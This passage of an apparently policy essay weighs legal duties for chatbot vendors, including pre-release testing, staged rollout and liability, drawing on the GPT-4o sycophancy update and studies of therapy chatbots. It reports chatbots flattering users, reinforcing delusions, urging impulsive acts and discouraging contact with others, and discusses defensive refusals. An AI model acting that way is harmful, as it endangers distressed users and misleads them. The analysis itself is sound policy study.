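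A vendor could satisfy a badly written testing duty by simulating a few mildly unhappy users for ten messages and filing a report. To discourage this, the law could require the vendor to estimate before a release how often each kind of harmful reply would occur, then publish the actual rate afterwards, much as Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Careless tests would tend to produce bad forecasts, which everyone could see. An auditor would have to check the published rates, since the vendor could otherwise manipulate them to match its forecasts.

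Ramakrishnan raised a harder problem. Liability can discourage vendors from investigating, because claimants can use the results in court. Vendors that must run a test can't protect themselves by skipping it, but they can still choose a version that is unlikely to find much.

Other industries protect some safety information to encourage people to share it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty. Under a 2005 US law, analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations are generally confidential and unavailable to claimants, but this protection does not extend to patients' original medical records.

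A chatbot law could let vendors withhold their analysis from claimants while leaving the chat logs available to them. This protection makes most sense for investigations that go beyond the legal minimum. Vendors would have to run the required tests anyway, so keeping those results secret would deprive injured users of evidence without encouraging much extra testing.

Vendors may worry that fixing a fault will look like an admission. US federal courts generally do not let claimants use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence or a defect. California has a similar rule, but its courts do not apply it to strict liability claims, so vendors there have more reason to worry.

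A safe harbour would go further and protect vendors that take the required steps from some or all liability. Full immunity would be a mistake, because a vendor that had completed the required tests would have little legal reason to look for dangers that legislators had not thought of. Finding such dangers is a main purpose of process duties.

Under a better version, courts would presume that a vendor had taken reasonable care if it had completed the steps. A claimant could rebut this by showing that the vendor ignored a warning or knew its tests were inadequate. American drug law does not grant full immunity either. In 2009 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a drug's label did not prevent an injured patient from claiming that its warnings were inadequate.

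### A sample duty, applied to the GPT-4o update

A duty to test updates might read as follows, though the numbers are only illustrative:

> Before a vendor gives a newly trained version of its chatbot to more than 1% of its users, it must:
>
> (a) test that version, with memory and other features switched on, in conversations of at least 200 messages with simulated users who show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence;
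>
> (b) record, before testing begins, the rate of harmful replies above which it will not release the version;
>
> (c) investigate any concern a tester raises about the chatbot's behaviour, and record the findings; and
>
> (d) give the version to a random group of users for at least 14 days, compare signs of crisis in that group with those among similar users of the previous version, and withdraw the new version if its users show materially more of them.

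OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so a duty that covered only major changes might not have applied to it. The duty discussed here covers any newly trained version.

Clause (a) would probably have exposed the problem because it requires the vendor to find out how the chatbot responds to a manic user, though it does not mention sycophancy. OpenAI later said the update validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, which would be dangerous for such a user. The vendor could therefore have detected the harm without first knowing that sycophancy would cause it.

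Clause (b) would have been less reliable. Researchers have since found that GPT-4o reinforced delusions even without this update. A strict limit might therefore have blocked earlier versions too, while a lenient one might have allowed the update. A regulator would need to review vendors' limits.

Clause (c) would have required OpenAI to investigate its testers' doubts instead of overriding them. After a hurried investigation, OpenAI might still have concluded that only the tone had changed.

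Clause (d) would have limited the number of people exposed. One per cent of ChatGPT's users at the time was 5 million people. About 3,500 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to OpenAI's later estimate. OpenAI would probably have detected a 10% increase in that number if it had a comparison group of the same size and software to count the signs. It did not publish its first estimates until six months later. A 14-day trial would have been long enough to reveal the flattery, which users noticed within days, but it could easily miss a dependence that takes three months to develop.

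## Are the duties worth their cost?

A duty to test every update and release it in stages would cost vendors money, delay some improvements and change how chatbots respond to distressed users. Injured users can already sue, so the case for regulation depends on what it would achieve that lawsuits don't.

### Liability or regulation?

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that help to decide which of the two controls a risk better:

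1. whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
2. whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause
3. whether it might escape a lawsuit
4. how much each system costs to run

One reason to prefer liability to regulation is that companies sometimes know more than regulators, and a company that must pay for harm can choose the best precautions itself. Chatbot vendors hold the logs and choose the training rewards, so they know far more than any regulator. But a regulator needs less knowledge to impose a process duty, because it can require a vendor to measure how often its chatbot reinforces delusions even if the regulator doesn't know the answer in advance.

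Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, says that liability works well when victims naturally see how the harm came about. Someone hit by a car knows what happened, but a person whose delusion grew over weeks of chatting may never suspect the chatbot, and their relatives may never see the logs.

The second factor depends on the vendor. A companion app with $5 million in assets that causes ten injuries, with losses of $3 million each, can pay only a sixth of the total, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. The largest vendors could pay the full amount. Regulation is therefore most useful for small companies, although they are also the least able to afford compliance.

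The third factor clearly favours regulation. Suppose only one seriously injured user in ten sues and wins. The vendor then expects to pay $300,000 for each $3 million injury, so it has no financial reason to spend $1 million preventing one. By Shavell's formula, damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay, or $30 million per successful claim here. To set that amount, a court would have to know how many injured users never sued. Calvert (2026), who thinks the First Amendment protects chatbots' replies, points out in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that settlements also leave the main legal questions open, including causation.

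Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. These costs arise only after someone is hurt, whereas regulation also burdens vendors whose chatbots hurt nobody. A required $2 million test costs 0.4 cents per user for a chatbot with 500 million users, and $40 per user for one with 50,000.

The factors conflict, as they often do. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and lawsuits miss some of the harm. For chatbots, this suggests requiring vendors to take a modest set of steps and holding them liable for dangers the regulator overlooked.

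Regulation can also help vendors. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that courts make mistakes, and the resulting uncertainty discourages companies from doing useful things. Clear safety standards reduce the uncertainty if compliance lowers the penalties or, in some situations, rules out liability. A vendor that cannot guess what a jury will call careless might stop its chatbot from discussing grief, but might allow those conversations if the law specified which tests to run. This assumes that the regulator can set good standards, which is hard when nobody understands the failures well.

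### What chatbots do for distressed users

If duties make chatbots less available or less helpful, people lose whatever good the chatbots were doing. The best-known evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau studied 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned about half to use Therabot and the rest to a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Some users would have improved anyway, but as a group they improved significantly more than the people on the waiting list.

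Therabot had far more supervision than any consumer chatbot could have. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, in total about one intervention for every four users. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously" in mental health.

The small trial of ChatGPT mentioned earlier, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, is closer to ordinary use. It compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no treatment among 147 adults. Both chatbots lowered scores on one depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation, with no significant difference between them. Neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o, so the model that reinforced some people's delusions may also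 have eased depression in others. The trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, which probably ruled out many of the people most at risk.

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.59. The effect in any one new setting is even less certain. It could range from −0.85 to 1.67, so a new chatbot could help people a great deal or make them considerably worse. Chatbots that mainly offered company did better than those that helped with tasks, which is a reason to hesitate before banning warmth in chatbots. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a purpose-built well-being chatbot, also reports benefits, but some of them may have come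 from taking part rather than from the chatbot's content.

Averages also don't show which users are harmed most. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Three-quarters found it helpful often or very often, and 3% found it harmful that often. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported similar benefits to other participants, but more reliance on AI and more harmful replies. Of the 21 participants who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year, 19 said a chatbot had encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The survey relied on people's memories and could not include anyone too ill to answer.

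Defenders of chatbots often argue that many users have no other source of help. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a national poll, gives this some support. In the past year, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health information, compared with 14% of insured adults. Of those who asked AI about their mental health, 58% did not follow up with a professional.

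But many users already receive mental health care. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 71% of respondents were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason they gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62%), and half as many said they could not afford professional help. In another survey, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 64% of the users who were in treatment had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Neither survey represents all users, but both suggest that people often tell a chatbot things they will not tell anyone else.

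Rules that depend on a product's stated purpose can backfire if they deter a company from offering emotional support and its users move to general chatbots that the rules do not cover. Slingshot AI withdrew its well-being chatbot, Ash, from Britain in January 2026 because it was unsure how regulators would treat the product. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) asked former users where they had mainly turned instead. General AI tools were the most common answer, at 27%, while 26% had sought no support. Only 8% relied mainly on a private therapist and 5% on the National Health Service. These percentages are uncertain because only 5.3% of the people invited responded and Slingshot employed most of the researchers.

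### Defensive replies

A vendor worried about lawsuits or fines might design its chatbot to protect the company, for instance by giving a distressed user a hotline number and refusing to say more. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in 17 chatbots tested in September 2026. In 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

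The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time. Once the user declined, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept going through all ten refusals. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after the user declined. The researchers tested the chatbots through a programming interface without standing instructions, so the vendors' own apps may respond more cautiously.

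A chatbot could be persistent without showing much care. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Across all the chatbots, when they urged the user to seek help, they asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of those replies.

Referrals may also achieve little by themselves. Varadarajan and colleagues detected no link between chatbots suggesting professional or crisis support and users contacting a professional. Users whose chatbots more often suggested a friend or relative were more likely to contact someone they trusted, but because this was a survey, the suggestion may not have been the reason. One participant in five was afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him during a hospital stay.

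Regulators could discourage defensive design by counting an abrupt refusal as a failure, just like a dangerous reply. A test could check whether the chatbot continues the conversation, asks about safety and helps the user identify what makes it hard to get help. Clinicians would first have to agree on what a good reply is, and Nepal and colleagues say it is still unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

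### Privacy and age checks

Monitoring involves analysing conversations that may include things people have told nobody else. In a KFF poll, 77% of adults were worried about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Users who suspect that someone is reading their conversations may stop confiding in the chatbot, and those who fear being hospitalised against their will may be the first to stop.

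How intrusive monitoring is depends on who reads the conversations. Suppose a law required a person to review the conversations of every ChatGPT user who shows signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users show such signs each week. At five minutes per user, the reviews would take about 2,500 full-time staff 100,000 hours a week. Strangers would also be reading some very private conversations, many of which the software had flagged by mistake.

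Software could count the signs of crisis for each version of the chatbot and show staff only the totals. Since OpenAI's systems already flag messages, this would intrude little further on users' privacy. Totals would not be enough for a duty to alert relatives or the police, because the vendor would have to identify the user. That is a good reason to limit such a duty to explicit and imminent threats.

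Age checks affect adults too. The digital rights group EFF objects that the GUARD Act, the Senate bill to keep under-18s off AI companions, would tie chatbot use to people's real identities, for example through financial records. Millions of Americans lack the documents or accounts needed for such checks. In a letter to senators, EFF (2026) also cites a hack of an age-verification company. Reason Foundation opposes the bill on similar grounds in *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*.

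A law can lead to age checks without requiring them. Mullin (2026), in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*, warns that duties based on what a company "should have known" about a user's age push it towards checking. This standard, called constructive knowledge, helps injured users in negligence cases, but here it gives companies a reason to collect more data about everyone.

Most of the burden of age checks comes from duties that protect only children. A duty to test a chatbot with simulated vulnerable users applies to the product, so the vendor does not need to know anyone's age. Extending such duties to adults would not increase the need for age checks, though banning particular features for children would.

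### Adults who want a flattering companion

Some adults enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them, and a government needs a good reason to interfere. But limits on sycophancy may conflict less with what users want than they seem to. When Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed people on how important seven qualities were in emotional support from AI, participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest and warmth lowest. They also objected to sycophancy more firmly than to any other behaviour in the survey.

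Users have approved of potentially distorting conversations with Claude, which suggests that people do not always choose what they say they want. A duty to reduce sycophancy can therefore be defended as giving people what they prefer on reflection. This defence doesn't extend to a two-hour daily limit or a ban on companionship for adults, which would replace their judgement with the legislature's. Letting adults choose the chatbot's tone would respect their judgement, but a manic user might choose the most flattering setting when they most needed a different one. So the safeguards for people in crisis should stay on regardless of the tone.

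Critics of AB 1064, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, objected that its rule against sycophancy would make companies and regulators "arbiters of what is factual", according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Industry groups gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A regulator could avoid most such disputes by testing whether a chatbot's answers change to match the user's beliefs. If it tells a believer that a claim is true and a doubter that it is false, it is sycophantic whichever of them is right. This test would miss a false belief that the chatbot endorsed to everyone.

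### Small companies and open models

EFF argues that the GUARD Act would strengthen the biggest AI companies and "crush smaller developers". Amendments raised the bill's maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. Small companies might respond by blocking young users or removing conversational features.

Exempting small companies would leave their users with little protection, because lawsuits also deter a company less when it cannot pay damages. Making compliance cheaper would be better. A regulator could provide a free set of simulated users for testing, and a company that builds on a tested model could test only what it has added, such as memory or an invented character. The savings would be limited, because memory can change how a model behaves throughout a conversation.

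Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can test a model before releasing it but cannot monitor conversations or withdraw copies afterwards. A duty to do either would effectively ban these models. A full exemption is also hard to justify, because the open-weight models that Aquilina and colleagues tested confirmed delusions far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The law could require the developer to test the model and publish the results, and leave monitoring and correction to any company that offers it to the public as a chatbot. People who run a model on their own computers would have less protection than users of those chatbots, though more privacy.

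### Rules that go out of date

If a regulator had enforced California's rule on suicide protocols by checking only for a first referral, all 17 chatbots tested by Nepal and colleagues would have received almost perfect marks. That check would have missed what the chatbots did after the user declined. The test included two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version stopped suggesting outside help sooner. The researchers do not know why, and stopping sooner is not always worse, but regulators cannot detect the change with a rule that covers only the first reply.

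Legislators could state the aim in the statute, let an agency revise the tests every year, and give the more detailed rules an expiry date. Vendors would then be less certain about what they must do, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer see certainty as the main benefit of regulation. A reasonable compromise would be to judge each version of a chatbot by the tests in force when the vendor released it.

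### Precaution and the cost of waiting

Advocates of strict rules reply that legislators should not wait for better evidence while people are being hurt. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the group's founder, James Steyer, called AB 1064 "desperately needed" to protect children from companion chatbots that could be deadly. The 2026 policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* also urgently calls for regulation.

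The precautionary argument has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for doing nothing. This is hard to dispute and supports duties to test and monitor. In the strong version, a vendor may not release a product until it has shown the product is safe. Supporters can point out that a death is permanent, unlike a delay in releasing a feature.

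Critics reply that withholding a product can also cause irreversible harm. If a chatbot would have talked someone through a suicidal crisis, that person could die if it is kept off the market. The strong version would then count against both releasing the chatbot and withholding it. Newsom made a milder form of this argument in the veto message, saying that teenagers must learn to use AI safely and cannot if the law keeps it from them.

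A duty to test updates before release also delays the ones that make a chatbot safer. Suppose nine updates in ten each prevent ten serious injuries a month, and the tenth causes 100 before the vendor withdraws it. Holding every update back for a 14-day trial would allow about five injuries that each good update would have prevented, or 45 in all, but avoid most of the 100. If only one update in 30 were harmful, the delays would allow about 145 injuries, and the rule would do more harm than good. A law could reduce the harm from delays by letting vendors release urgent safety fixes at once and test them afterwards.

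### Three products compared

The balance differs between kinds of chatbot, mainly because users would lose different things if a vendor restricted or withdrew the product.

| Product | What users would lose | Duties that seem worth their cost |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Help with work, study and health, and someone to confide in at any hour | Long-conversation tests, staged release and monitoring by totals |
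| Companion app for adults | Company that they have chosen, with uncertain benefits | The same tests, plus checks for dependence and a ban on discouraging users from leaving |
| Companion app for children | Less, provided that they can still use a general assistant | All of these, plus bans on romance, claims to be conscious and encouraging secrecy |

Testing a general assistant costs very little per user, and the vendor can usually afford it. Restricting emotional topics would be a much greater burden, because people confide in an assistant they already use for other things.

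Adults who buy a companion app are paying partly for attachment, so a vendor may profit from the dependence that a regulator wants to prevent. Chatbots that offered company did well in the pooled trials, but the two companionship trials described earlier found no clear benefit after three or four weeks. This evidence justifies requiring vendors to look for harm, but not overriding adults' choices.

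Stricter rules are easier to justify for children, who have less experience to help them judge a chatbot's claims about itself and whose parents may not see the conversations. Common Sense Media and its allies told the California Legislature that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion and that about a third of users reported negative experiences. There is also little evidence of benefit to weigh against the risk, since the review by Zhang and colleagues found a lack of studies on young children. However, EFF notes that a complete ban would prevent uses such as an isolated teenager practising conversation, or a parent on military deployment setting up an AI storyteller for a young child.

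Whether the duties are worthwhile depends largely on how the law defines a companion. The industry groups that opposed AB 1064 argued that its definition also covered general assistants, and that vendors could comply only by excluding everyone under 18. If so, teenagers would have lost both companions and general assistants. According to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in a year, and 40% of those received no mental health care. A ban on companions should therefore still let teenagers use a general assistant that can discuss depression.
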